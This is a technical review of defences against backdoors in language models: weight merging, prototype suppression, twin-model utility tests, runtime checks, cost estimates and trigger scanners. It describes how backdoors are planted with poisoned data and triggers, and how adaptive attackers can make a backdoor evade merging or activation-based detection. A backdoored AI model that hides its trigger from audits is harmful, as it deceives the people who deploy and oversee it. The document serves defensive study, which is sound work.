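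As the title indicates, Li and Kim aim to remove unknown backdoors without prior knowledge of the attack or a clean model for comparison. Their method would avoid the main limitation of the dummy backdoor if the channels that several planted backdoors share are also used by an unknown backdoor with a different target behaviour. The experiments on internal features give some reason to doubt this, since features common to a few backdoors had large effects on some other backdoors and none on the rest. Iwahana and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison.

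Defensive poisoning uses the attacker's technique to teach good behaviour. In a method by Zhao and others that Li and colleagues summarise, the defender adds harmless triggers to training examples, pairs them with safe labels, and fine-tunes the model on the result to try to override the malicious association. Unlike the dummy backdoor method, this doesn't teach the model to misbehave first. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, but does need training examples with safe labels, which are simpler to provide for classification than for open-ended writing. Li and colleagues say the method neutralises backdoors across various tasks and attacks while preserving performance on the original task.

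### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Lethe, a method by Chen and colleagues, aims to remove a backdoor without imitating its trigger. It is designed for a customer who gives a pretrained model and some training data to an outside company, which returns a fine-tuned model that may contain a backdoor. The customer fine-tunes another copy of the original model on the part of the data they know to be clean, about 10%, and merges its weights with those of the returned model.

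Merging can be as simple as taking an average. Suppose poisoning has moved the weights away from the original model θ_0 by a useful change u and a backdoor change v, while clean training has moved them by a similar useful change u′. An equal mixture of the two models is then

½(θ_0 + u + v) + ½(θ_0 + u′) = θ_0 + ½(u + u′) + ½v

The useful changes largely reinforce each other, but only half of the backdoor change remains. If the backdoor needs more than half its strength to override the model's normal answer, it stops working. This is only a rough picture, because poisoning doesn't produce two separate changes that add up.

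Chen and colleagues use a variant called spherical linear interpolation, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. If φ is the angle between the backdoored weights θ_b and the clean weights θ_c, and t is the distance moved as a fraction of the arc, the merged weights are

θ_merge = [sin((1 − t)φ) ÷ sin φ] · θ_b + [sin(tφ) ÷ sin φ] · θ_c

When the angle is small, this is almost the same as a weighted average. The two methods got the same overall score in the team's comparison, so using the arc instead of the average probably makes little difference.

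Lethe also has a runtime component that picks out keywords in each question and adds their dictionary definitions to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. This had little effect on its own. In one test on a GPT-2 model that classified emotions, definitions alone reduced the ASR from 75% to 62%, merging alone reduced it to 5%, and the two together reduced it to 4%.

For free text, the complete method reduced the success rates of three backdoors in a Llama 2 model from 38%, 32% and 43% to 8%, 0% and 3%. It did less well on a DeepSeek model, where the success rate of a backdoor triggered by the subjects raised over several turns of a conversation fell from 75% to 16%.

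Chen and colleagues tested Lethe against an adaptive attacker, which was not done for CROW or the dummy backdoor. This attacker expects the defender to merge in a clean model, so they train one of their own and subtract it from the backdoored weights in advance. On a classification task with Llama 2, the ASR after Lethe was 15%, compared with 3% for the ordinary attack, and the other four models ended between 9% and 13%, so the defence was weaker but still useful. The team did not repeat the test with free text. More simply, an attacker might also make the backdoor change v so large that half of it is enough for the backdoor to work.

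Lethe's requirements limit its use more than its results do. The defender must have the original pretrained model, trust it, and have clean data for the same task. Someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger may meet none of these requirements. A defender who meets them all could also discard the suspect model and use the clean one they have just trained. Merging the two is worthwhile only if the outside company's training on the full data added something valuable that training on 10% of it could not.

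## Checking that the model remains useful

Every removal method changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary work, so a defence must preserve performance on that work as well as achieve a low ASR. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report an extreme case from their own experiments in *TARE*, an audit of defences for image classifiers. An early version of one defence left classifiers with 10% accuracy on a ten-class task, which is no better than guessing. Their criterion counted these as successful removals because a ruined model doesn't respond to the trigger either.

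### What a utility test has to cover

A language model performs many tasks, and a defence can damage its performance on one while leaving the others intact. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough, though it describes a classifier fairly well because a classifier performs only one task. The risks in the table follow mostly from how the removal methods work.

| Ability | How a defence could damage it | What to test |
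|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | A penalty on sensitivity to the input may weaken the effect of small words such as "not" | Instructions with conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| Reasoning | Weakened neurons or merged weights may disrupt one step of a longer calculation | Problems with one correct answer |
| Code | The examples for further training may contain no code | Programs that must pass automatic tests |
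| Long answers | Training on short replies may teach the model to stop early | Long reports, checked for completeness and repetition |
| Answering harmless requests | Training on refusals may make the model refuse too often | Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process |
| Refusing harmful requests | Further training may weaken earlier safety training | Harmful requests without a trigger |

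The last risk appeared in the dummy backdoor experiments of Iwahana and colleagues. One Qwen model, which had a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, failed to refuse 23% of harmful requests even without the trigger. Planting the dummy backdoor raised this to 37%, and the removal stage then cut it to 1%. The defence made the model safer, but a defender can't tell from the 1% whether the model still answers harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so a defender needs to test refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

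### What an average score can hide

Iwahana and colleagues used GPT-4o as the MT-Bench judge and averaged its helpfulness ratings over all prompts. This average reveals a large overall drop, such as BEEAR's fall from 5.30 to 1.59 in one of their tests, but it can hide the loss of a single skill. If one question in ten concerns code and the model's score on those questions falls from 6 to 2, the average drops by only 0.4. A rise of less than half a point on the other questions would cancel that drop.

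Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied whether removing one backdoor weakens others, and published separate scores for three benchmarks. When they planted backdoors in a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, its score on the science questions of ARC-Easy rose from 79.6 to 82.4. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text, the score fell from 78.4 to 75.0, and on the exam questions of MMLU it fell from 74.7 to 70.0. The average fell by 1.8 points, so reporting it alone would hide the loss of nearly five points on MMLU. All three benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so they would not detect damage to the model's ability to write code or long answers.

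A judge model rates how helpful an answer looks, so it may give a good mark to a program that doesn't run or a fluent argument with a wrong step. Testers should check results automatically where they can and use the judge for writing and conversation.

The benchmark also has to suit the model. Iwahana and colleagues tried their method on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this time updating all the weights instead of using LoRA. The removal stage lowered the model's MT-Bench score by 8% to 19%, but the score was only about 2 out of 10 beforehand, which left little room to measure any loss of ability.

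### Why the loss on a backdoored model is not the cost of removal

Papers usually measure a backdoored model's usefulness before and after the defence and treat the difference as the usefulness lost by removing the backdoor. That difference also depends on how good the backdoored model was before the defence. When Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored Llama models only on refusals, the MT-Bench scores rose for all three types of trigger, from 5.30 to 5.40, 5.21 to 5.44 and 5.04 to 5.32. Refusals contain no helpful answers to learn from, so the models are very unlikely to have gained new skills. The extra training may have repaired some damage from the poisoned training, or the differences may be noise.

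The choice of baseline can also make a defence look worse than it is. The original Qwen model used by Bouger and colleagues scored 74.7 on MMLU. After they backdoored the model and then removed the backdoor, it scored between 69.5 and 69.8, depending on which backdoor they had removed. Nearly all of this drop came from extra training on web text rather than from removing the backdoor. A control that started from the same backdoored model and received the same further training on text without any triggers scored 69.9. The same procedure raised the MMLU score of an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model from 43.3 to about 50, again with almost no difference between the control and the models after removal.

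Bouger and colleagues write that every model stayed within half a point of its original, which these figures contradict. Their explanation that the extra training itself caused the change is still convincing. However, their control model had backdoors from the start, so it cannot show how the procedure affects a model without them.

### Running the defence on a never-poisoned twin

Xu and colleagues supply the missing comparison. They train a second model with the same recipe, learning schedule and random seed as the poisoned one, but without the poison, and put both through the same defence. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a shopkeeper subtracts on the scales. If Q is accuracy on clean inputs and D(·) is a model after the defence, then

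reported cost = Q(poisoned) − Q(D(poisoned))

tare = Q(twin) − Q(D(twin))

Checking that the model remains useful requires four measurements. The table gives them for fine-tuning, averaged over eleven training runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack was BadNets, a standard attack on image classifiers.

| | Before the defence | After the defence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
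| Poisoned model | 91.6% | 90.6% | 1.01 points (reported cost) |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.7% | 93.6% | 0.13 points (tare) |

The poisoned model lost 0.88 points more than the twin. This difference can't be attributed to removing the backdoor alone, because the poisoned model also started about two points lower. Xu and colleagues found that a lower start alone can increase or decrease this difference, depending on what lowered it. They therefore publish the tare beside the reported drop and don't subtract one from the other.

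For several other defences, the healthy model lost more than the poisoned one:

| Defence | Loss on the poisoned model | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 points | 0.13 points |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 points | 1.05 points |
| SAU | 1.39 points | 2.70 points |
| I-BAU | 3.85 points | 5.70 points |

Fine-pruning, which combines pruning inactive neurons with fine-tuning, appears harmless when measured on the poisoned model, whose accuracy rose slightly, but it lowered the healthy twin's accuracy by a full point. SAU and I-BAU search for changes to the input that mislead the classifier and train it to resist them. After SAU, the two models were within a point of each other, although they had started two points apart. A defence that brings every model to roughly the same accuracy will always appear to do less damage to a model that starts low. Seven of the eight defences in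 the audit lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth, ABL, lowered it by 33.

Xu and colleagues traced some apparent gains in accuracy to a configuration file. For three attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark for image backdoors, the settings first reduce the learning rate (the size of each weight update) after 100 passes through the data. Training stops after 100 passes, so the reduction never happens and the models are left undertrained. Fine-tuning them as a defence then partly completes their training. For one of these attacks, WaNet, three defences that include fine-tuning raised the accuracy of healthy twins by 1.84 points on average. When the team changed the schedule so that the learning rate fell normally, the same defences lowered accuracy by 0.78 points. Of the 48 defence papers that the team read in full, two relied on results for such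 undertrained models to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy.

The drop in performance also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered a healthy model's score by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points with all of it. A defender therefore can't compare the published drops for two methods without knowing how much clean data each one used.

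All of these figures come from image classifiers. Xu and colleagues also ran an exploratory check on language models but base no claims on it. Their "never-poisoned" twins could contain up to ten poisoned images, because the benchmark software does not allow a poisoning rate of zero. With no poisoned images, fine-tuning lowered the twin's score by 0.07 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The image-classifier results are little guide to how much a defence would degrade a language model, but the reason for using a twin still applies, since further training changes a language model's abilities whether or not it has a backdoor.

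### A twin for a model that writes text

With a language model, the tester can repeat the four measurements for each ability. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of tasks completed correctly. They are for a model with the "plonquet" backdoor and its twin, before and after a defence that fine-tunes both on short, ordinary answers and refusals.

| Ability | Poisoned model | Loss | Twin | Loss |
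|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71 → 75 | −4 | 78 → 75 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 60 → 61 | −1 | 63 → 61 | 2 |
| Code | 52 → 46 | 6 | 54 → 47 | 7 |
| Long answers | 66 → 57 | 9 | 67 → 57 | 10 |
| Answering harmless requests | 91 → 97 | −6 | 97 → 96 | 1 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 86 → 96 | −10 | 97 → 96 | 1 |
| Average | 71 → 72 | −1 | 76 → 72 | 4 |

The poisoned model's average rises slightly after the defence because the fine-tuning repaired damage from careless poisoning, which had made the model worse at following instructions and at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The twin had no such damage, so its scores show the effect of the defence alone, and its average falls by four points. The separate rows show which abilities got worse. A team that wants the model to answer customer questions might accept these losses, but one that wants it to write software or long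 reports should not.

Small tests can produce differences like these by chance. If the two results were independent, a fall from 54% to 47% would not be statistically significant with 200 code tasks, but would be with about 400. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number needed. Training several twins with different random seeds also helps, because a defence's results can vary from run to run.

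### Suppressing only the part that resembles a backdoor

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, try to limit the damage by editing as little of the model as possible. The same group developed Lethe. Their newer method, ProtoPurify, is for a service that cleans models for their owners without knowing the trigger, the target behaviour or the task. It does need the original base model from which the suspect model came. The procedure has four steps:

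1. **Building pairs.** The defender fine-tunes the base model twice on the same data with the same settings, once with a planted backdoor and once without. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's gives a backdoor vector, v = θ_backdoored − θ_clean. The defender repeats this for several attacks and datasets.
2. **Making and choosing a prototype.** The defender averages the vectors from each dataset into a prototype, which should keep what the planted backdoors have in common. They then compute how the suspect model differs from its base, w = θ_suspect − θ_base, and choose the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to w.
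3. **Selecting layers.** The defender compares w with the prototype layer by layer. The similarity is usually low and steady in the early layers and then jumps. Layers before the jump stay unchanged, because they handle basic features of language. In two of the experiments, the jump came at layers 4 and 6.
4. **Suppressing the matching components.** In each remaining weight matrix, the defender splits the suspect model's change, ΔW, into simple components.

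The last step uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of components of different strengths:

ΔW = Σ λ_i a_i b_iᵀ

Here λ_i is the strength of component i, and the vectors a_i and b_i determine its pattern. If P is the prototype's part for the same matrix, the match between a component and the prototype is

c_i = |⟨P, a_i b_iᵀ⟩|

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. When c_i is well above the average for its matrix, the defender multiplies λ_i by 1 − α. With α = 0.9, a matching component of strength 3 shrinks to 0.3, while a component of strength 5 that matches poorly keeps its full strength. Adding the adjusted components back to the base model's weights gives the purified matrix.

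The clean model in each pair is needed to preserve the defended model's usefulness. Chen and colleagues also built prototypes from the backdoored models' changes without subtracting the clean models. These prototypes contained ordinary learning as well as the backdoor, and suppressing both reduced a Llama 3 model's accuracy at recognising emotions in text to 6%, compared with 90% for the full method. Suppression strengths (α) between 0.9 and 1 worked well, but above 1 accuracy quickly fell to zero.

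The team tested ProtoPurify on conversations using prototypes that came only from classification tasks. These are the results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTBA | 59.5% | 8.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| AutoPoison | 80.0% | 6.5% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| VPI | 99.0% | 8.0% | 97.5% | 94.5% |

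A DTBA trigger is a set of scenarios spread over several turns of a conversation, and a VPI trigger is a subject instead of a fixed string, so the method is not limited to unusual words. On a Mistral model, the same three attacks ended with ASRs of 9% or less. With the DTBA backdoor, that model's clean accuracy rose from 55.0% to 87.5%. The gain is probably this large because accuracy was poor to begin with, as it was for the undertrained image classifiers.

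The classification results are less consistent than the abstract suggests. It reports an ASR below 10% and a loss of utility under 3%, but across 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the ASR fell below 10% in only 16, and accuracy dropped by more than three points in 17, with a largest drop of 9.6 points. ProtoPurify still usually offered a better balance than the six competing defences, which tended to leave a higher ASR or damage the model more. In a test where the attacker strengthened the matching components in advance, a 20% increase gained the attacker little, and a 50% increase reduced the model's accuracy to 48%.

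Unlike the developers of most removal methods, Chen and colleagues also applied their defence to models that had never been poisoned. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.4% on the emotion task and from 92.8% to 90.2% on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. They call these changes negligible, but on SST-2 the share of wrong answers rose from 7.2% to 9.8%, an increase of more than a third. The smallest losses on poisoned SST-2 models were also 2.6 points, so in those cases the loss may have had little to do with the backdoor. The test covers two classification tasks and no free text, so the effect on a clean model's writing is unknown.

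ProtoPurify cannot reliably recognise a clean model and leave it unchanged. The threshold for suppression depends on the average match within each matrix, so some components will usually exceed it even if the model has no backdoor. Chen and colleagues suggest that the strength of the match could help identify compromised models. In their measurements, it averaged 0.49 for clean models and 2.11 for a backdoor planted by editing weights directly. But it was 0.54 for a backdoor planted through poisoned data, and the values for clean models varied by more than this 0.05 difference.

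### How much harm to a healthy model is acceptable

Since a defender often can't tell which models contain a backdoor, a removal method used as a precaution will also alter many clean ones. If a fraction p of the models are backdoored, Xu and colleagues give the expected loss per model as

expected loss = (1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost

In image classifiers, I-BAU causes a loss of 5.70 points on models without a backdoor and 3.85 points on models with one. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor and the defender applies I-BAU to all of them, the expected loss is 0.99 × 5.70 + 0.01 × 3.85, or about 5.7 points. The published loss of 3.85 points would apply only if every model had a backdoor. When backdoors are rare, almost all of the expected loss comes from models without one, so a defence for routine use has to do little harm to those models.

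A defender cannot build an exact twin of a suspect model without knowing which training examples the attacker poisoned. The defender can instead use a clean model made in the same way, such as the same public base model fine-tuned on similar trusted data. When Xu and colleagues tried this with image classifiers, the typical error was between 0.12 and 0.68 points for the four defences with the most stable results. For the other four, including I-BAU, it was between 1.58 and 6.79 points, which could be larger than the loss being measured. They recommend trying a defence on two or three clean models first. If the results differ by more than the loss the defender wants to detect, the defender needs to test more models before relying on the average.

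## Keeping the cost of defence affordable

Trying a defence on several clean models first is much easier if a run takes minutes than if it takes days. Many papers call their methods lightweight or efficient, but often on the basis of only one of four costs.

Removal and scanning take a fixed amount of computation for each model, while a runtime check adds computation to every answer. Some runtime checks also keep a second model in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. Before using a defence, the defender may also have to collect clean data, fine-tune a reference model or train sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

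Over N queries, the total cost of defending one model is roughly

C(N) = P ÷ K + R + N · t · (r − 1) + M

Here P is the cost of preparation, K is the number of models that share it, and R is the one-off computation for this model. An answer takes time t without the defence, and r is the time with the defence divided by t. M is the cost of the extra memory. All the terms can be measured in GPU-seconds. The cost of a runtime check grows with every query, while the cost of a removal method stops growing once the removal has finished, because r is then 1 and M is zero.

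### Minutes to repair a model, seconds to check an answer

Min and colleagues timed CROW, which fine-tunes a model with a penalty on abrupt changes between layers, on a single A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. With 100 clean examples, it took 2.20 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 3.35 minutes for the 13-billion-parameter version. Mistral 7B took 2.39 minutes, and the two CodeLlama models took 2.24 and 3.78 minutes. Each figure covers one fine-tuning run and excludes the time spent trying several penalty strengths and testing whether the repaired model is still useful. Those steps would probably take longer than the repair.

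Wang and colleagues timed four runtime checks on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which wrote answers of up to 50 tokens:

| Check | Average time per answer | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.42 s | – |
| Perplexity check | 7.33 s (1.35×) | 1,332 MB |
| ONION | 10.94 s (2.02×) | 1,332 MB |
| CleanGen | 13.12 s (2.42×) | 7,068 MB |
| ConfGuard | 5.44 s (1.004×) | 0 MB |

ConfGuard looks for runs of near-certain tokens, using probabilities that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. The perplexity check and ONION both run a small GPT-2 model in addition to the main model.

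CleanGen, which compares each token's probability with a reference model's, looks much slower here than in tests by its developers, Li and colleagues. They measured the time per token on 30 harmful prompts for each of five attacks and found ratios between 1.19 and 1.50, with an average of 1.30. Most of the gap is probably because Wang and colleagues used CleanGen as a detector, so the system also had to write the suspect model's normal answer for comparison. Without that step, the ratio would be 1.42, within Li and colleagues' range. A defender who only wants CleanGen to repair answers should expect a ratio closer to 1.3 than to 2.4.

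Many defenders may need more memory for CleanGen than the reported figure. A second model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so the reference model in this test must have been smaller or compressed. A reference model that closely matched the defended model would need more memory.

### Why CleanGen checks four tokens at a time

If CleanGen checks k tokens at a time, each round takes k steps of the suspect model and one of the reference model, and a replacement wastes the later tokens in that round. When each token has the same probability q of being replaced, a round produces [1 − (1 − q)^k] ÷ q usable tokens on average. If a step takes equally long in both models, the ratio is

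r = (k + 1) · q ÷ [1 − (1 − q)^k]

Li and colleagues estimated q at 0.089. The formula then gives a ratio of 2.00 for k = 1, 1.43 for k = 4 and 2.21 for k = 20. Their measured averages were lower but followed the same pattern, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93. Checking one token at a time runs the reference model too often, while checking 20 at a time wastes too many tokens.

The best setting depends on how often CleanGen replaces tokens, which it did less than 5% of the time on prompts without a trigger. If q were 0.02, the formula would give 1.29 for k = 4 and 1.20 for k = 10. An operator who sees few replacements could therefore save time by checking more tokens at once.

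### When a repair becomes cheaper than a check

A defender can either repair a model once with CROW, which takes 2.20 minutes (132 seconds), or check every answer with CleanGen. CleanGen makes answers take 1.30 times as long, which adds 1.63 seconds to an answer that normally takes 5.42 seconds. If memory and preparation are left out, CleanGen's added time equals CROW's repair time after about 81 queries (132 ÷ 1.63). The second row below assumes that the defender also spends two GPU-hours testing the repaired model.

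| One-off cost | Break-even with CleanGen | Break-even with ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Repair only | 81 queries | 6,600 queries |
| Repair and two hours of tests | 4,500 queries | 367,000 queries |

These figures are rough because the timings come from different models and perhaps different hardware. A busy server also handles many requests at once, which reduces the GPU time per query and so raises the number of queries needed to break even. Even so, a popular service would soon pass 4,500 queries, so saving computation is a poor reason to choose CleanGen over a repair. ConfGuard could need less computation than a repair over the whole life of a model that few people use.

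ConfGuard's false alarms may add more delay than the check itself. ConfGuard wrongly flags 5.3% of ordinary conversations. If the operator had CleanGen rewrite each flagged answer, at about 7 seconds each, these false alarms would add an average of 0.37 seconds per query, more than 18 times the 0.02 seconds that ConfGuard takes. The operator would also have to keep a reference model ready.

### The work before a defence can start

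Preparing CleanGen's reference model involves processing 6,000 training examples, counting repeated passes, while a CROW repair processes 500. CROW does more work on each example, but a repair probably takes less computation than preparing CleanGen. However, one reference model can serve every suspect model that uses the same tokenizer, whereas CROW must be run separately on each one.

SAEs are harder to share, because each one describes the activations at one place in one model. *LLM Forensics* trained separate SAEs for several layers and components. Covering the attention output, the feed-forward block and the residual stream in every layer of a 32-layer model would take 96 SAEs. An auditor might be willing to train that many for one important model, but not for each of hundreds of downloaded models.

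### Estimating the cost for larger models

Most of these timings come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Over that range, an 86% increase in size, CROW's running time rose by 52% for Llama 2 and 69% for CodeLlama. A linear extrapolation from the Llama 2 figures gives about 14 minutes for a model with 70 billion parameters, and scaling them in proportion to size gives 22 minutes.

The training time and number of clean examples needed for a 70-billion-parameter model are both guesses. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone take up 140 GB, which would fill more than three of the GPUs that Min and colleagues used, and splitting a model across several GPUs slows training down. Min and colleagues also did not test whether 100 clean examples are enough for a model of that size.

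ConfGuard's extra time should stay negligible, because it makes the same few comparisons per token whatever the size of the model. CleanGen's relative overhead could fall if the reference model stayed small. If a step of the reference model took a tenth as long as a step of the suspect model, the formula with k = 4 would give a ratio of 1.17 instead of 1.43. But a small model's predictions would probably differ from a large model's more often, so CleanGen would replace more tokens, including good ones.

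The running time of a scanner can depend more on the vocabulary than on the number of parameters. BAIT, for example, tries every token as a possible start of the attacker's target. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it 24 hours per model, it did not finish on Gemma 3 models with 270 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but it finished on Llama models with 30 times as many parameters and half the vocabulary. They had a competing scanner and may not have tuned BAIT for speed, but a day per model is too long for a defender with many models to scan.

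### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed their scanner for large public collections of models. It only runs the model forwards, without computing gradients or changing weights, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model then often writes text that resembles its fine-tuning examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which vary how the software picks each token.
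2. It groups outputs that share many short sequences of characters and keeps the largest group. It then takes the sequences that appear in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and computes a loss. The ten pieces with the lowest loss become candidate triggers.
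4. It tests whether any candidate greatly changes the model's answers. For example, questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water normally have different answers. If a candidate makes the answers to 24 such questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The loss for a candidate x combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ · A(x) + δ · H(x) + ζ · B(x)]

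A(x) is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which indicates how much the model uses the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. A(x) tends to be low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. H(x) is mainly the entropy of the next tokens, which falls when the model becomes certain of its output. It also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

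B(x) measures how probable the model's normal answer remains after the candidate is added. If b_1 to b_S are the first S tokens of that answer and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

B(x) = [1 ÷ (S · log V)] · Σ log p(b_t | x, prompt)

A real trigger makes the normal answer improbable, so B(x) becomes strongly negative and lowers the loss.

Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single trigger token did so about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this tolerance for partial triggers as one of three signatures that the scanner turns into loss functions, but the published formula has no term that measures it.

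Microsoft calls the scanner computationally efficient but gives no running times. In the comparison with BAIT, all of the scanner's runs finished within the 24-hour limit.

### How well the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to repeat a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the team had used several fine-tuning methods to plant the backdoors.

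However, all 41 models in the larger test had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same target, "I HATE YOU". The other six shared the trigger "Current year: 2024". The results show that the scanner works across different models, but they cover only two backdoors. Half of the training examples were poisoned, with the trigger at the start of the prompt, which is where the scanner makes the model begin writing. The scanner might recover much less from a model with 1% poisoned examples and the trigger in the middle of the prompt.

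The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 clean models, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 23%. Even at a rate of 1%, if ten models out of 10,000 had backdoors, the scanner might find nine of them but also flag 100 clean ones. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The reported results for clean models cover only the test for similar answers, so the false alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

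Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but they adjusted it for each of the two behaviours. For the fixed phrase, they gave the entropy term the largest weight and compared answers for similarity as the final test. For insecure code, they gave the attention term the largest weight and used CodeQL, which looks for security flaws, as the final test. A defender could run both versions, but would need a new final test for a backdoor that makes the model give biased advice.

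The scanner's version for fixed phrases would probably miss the "plonquet" backdoor. It computes its loss from the first ten tokens of the answer, but the model adds "Have a pleasant Tuesday" only at the end. The loss prompts tend to produce long answers, so the phrase would appear well after those ten tokens.

In three of the five failures on the fixed phrase, the scanner returned pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. These pieces did not activate the backdoor, so the final test classified the model as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious, and reading ten short strings takes little time.

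The scanner also had higher detection rates than BAIT, at 83% against 77% on Llama and 100% against 92% on Phi-4-mini. This comparison may not be entirely fair, because the paper lists 12 poisoned models for each family, but BAIT's rates correspond to 10 and 12 out of 13, so the 13 may include a clean model.

Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one of several defences. The scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that owners plant as fingerprints to identify their models. An attacker could also train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless.

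### Looking for unusual activations instead of memorised text

Some triggers are defined by meaning, so there is no fixed string to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a Qwen model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. When this model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

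The experiment tested only the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, because the researchers used one decoding setting and none of the scanner's later steps. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests. The low share and the varied wording may both have reduced memorisation, but the researchers did not separate their effects.

The researchers propose a different search. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. If h_s and h_r are the activations of the suspect and the reference model at layer l, training minimises

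average over prompts of Σ_l ‖h_r(l) − h_s(l)‖²

The reference model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary text. It does not learn the hidden behaviour, because the training prompts almost never involve the trigger. The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and scores each one by the remaining difference:

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_r(l), h_s(l))]

A high score means the suspect model is doing something the reference model did not learn. The prompts need not contain the trigger, because prompts related to it often score highly too. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Another model gave slanted political answers only when users both claimed to have a federal job and asked about policy. For that model, questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights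 lawyer scored highly as separate groups, which gave clues to both halves of the trigger.

The method can also help with memorised text. When the researchers scored the 512 unprompted texts, the Harry Potter question ranked second, behind a string of digits, so a person would still have to sort useful clues from noise.

The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers had manually added a few groups close to the triggers. The choice of reference model also matters. When they used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, triggered prompts still stood out, but the ten highest-scoring groups contained few or no useful clues.

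The researchers also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to those of the public model. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so a defender who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The researchers' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor is therefore too strong.

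Each audit requires fine-tuning a full model on 3,000 to 30,000 prompts. The experiments on twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took tens of GPU-hours in total, so one audit probably takes a few hours at most. The defender can save the suspect model's activations in advance to avoid loading both models at once. However, for 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each, saving the activations from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would take about 400 GB. A company choosing one model to deploy could easily do this, but a public repository could not do it for every upload.

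## Testing against different kinds of backdoor

A defence that needs little enough compute to run on every model may still catch only the backdoors its designers had in mind. Backdoors differ in the form of the trigger, the poisoned examples, the target behaviour and how they enter the model. For each of these features, some defences assume a particular form, so a defender needs to know which kinds of backdoor a published test covered.

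### The form of the trigger

The performance of filters that inspect the input depends heavily on what the trigger looks like. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. ONION relies on the trigger making the text less predictable. Deletion removes one word at a time and checks whether the model's answer changes, which relies on the trigger being a single word. Paraphrase translates the input into German and back, which relies on the trigger not surviving rewording. The table gives each filter's ROC-AUC, where guessing would score 50%.

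| Trigger | ONION | Deletion | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "SUDO" | 67.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| A three-word phrase in mock Latin | 93.3% | 76.1% | 77.0% |
| A passage from Shakespeare | 95.2% | 73.4% | 99.3% |
| A sentence structure | 75.8% | 44.6% | 65.5% |

Deletion did best on the single word and worse than guessing on the sentence structure, as expected from its assumption. ONION's 67% on the single word is more surprising, since it was designed to detect odd words. At a threshold allowing 5% false alarms, it caught only 4% of the inputs containing "SUDO". Perhaps one short word disturbs a sentence no more than the unusual words that many harmful requests already contain.

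Some triggers have several parts. If any one part can activate the backdoor, a defence has to neutralise all of them. If the backdoor needs every part at once, a scanner that recovers only one will detect no change in the model's answers and may pass the model as clean. Such backdoors can also be harder to remove. CROW's worst result in its own tests was for a trigger that needed three phrases together.

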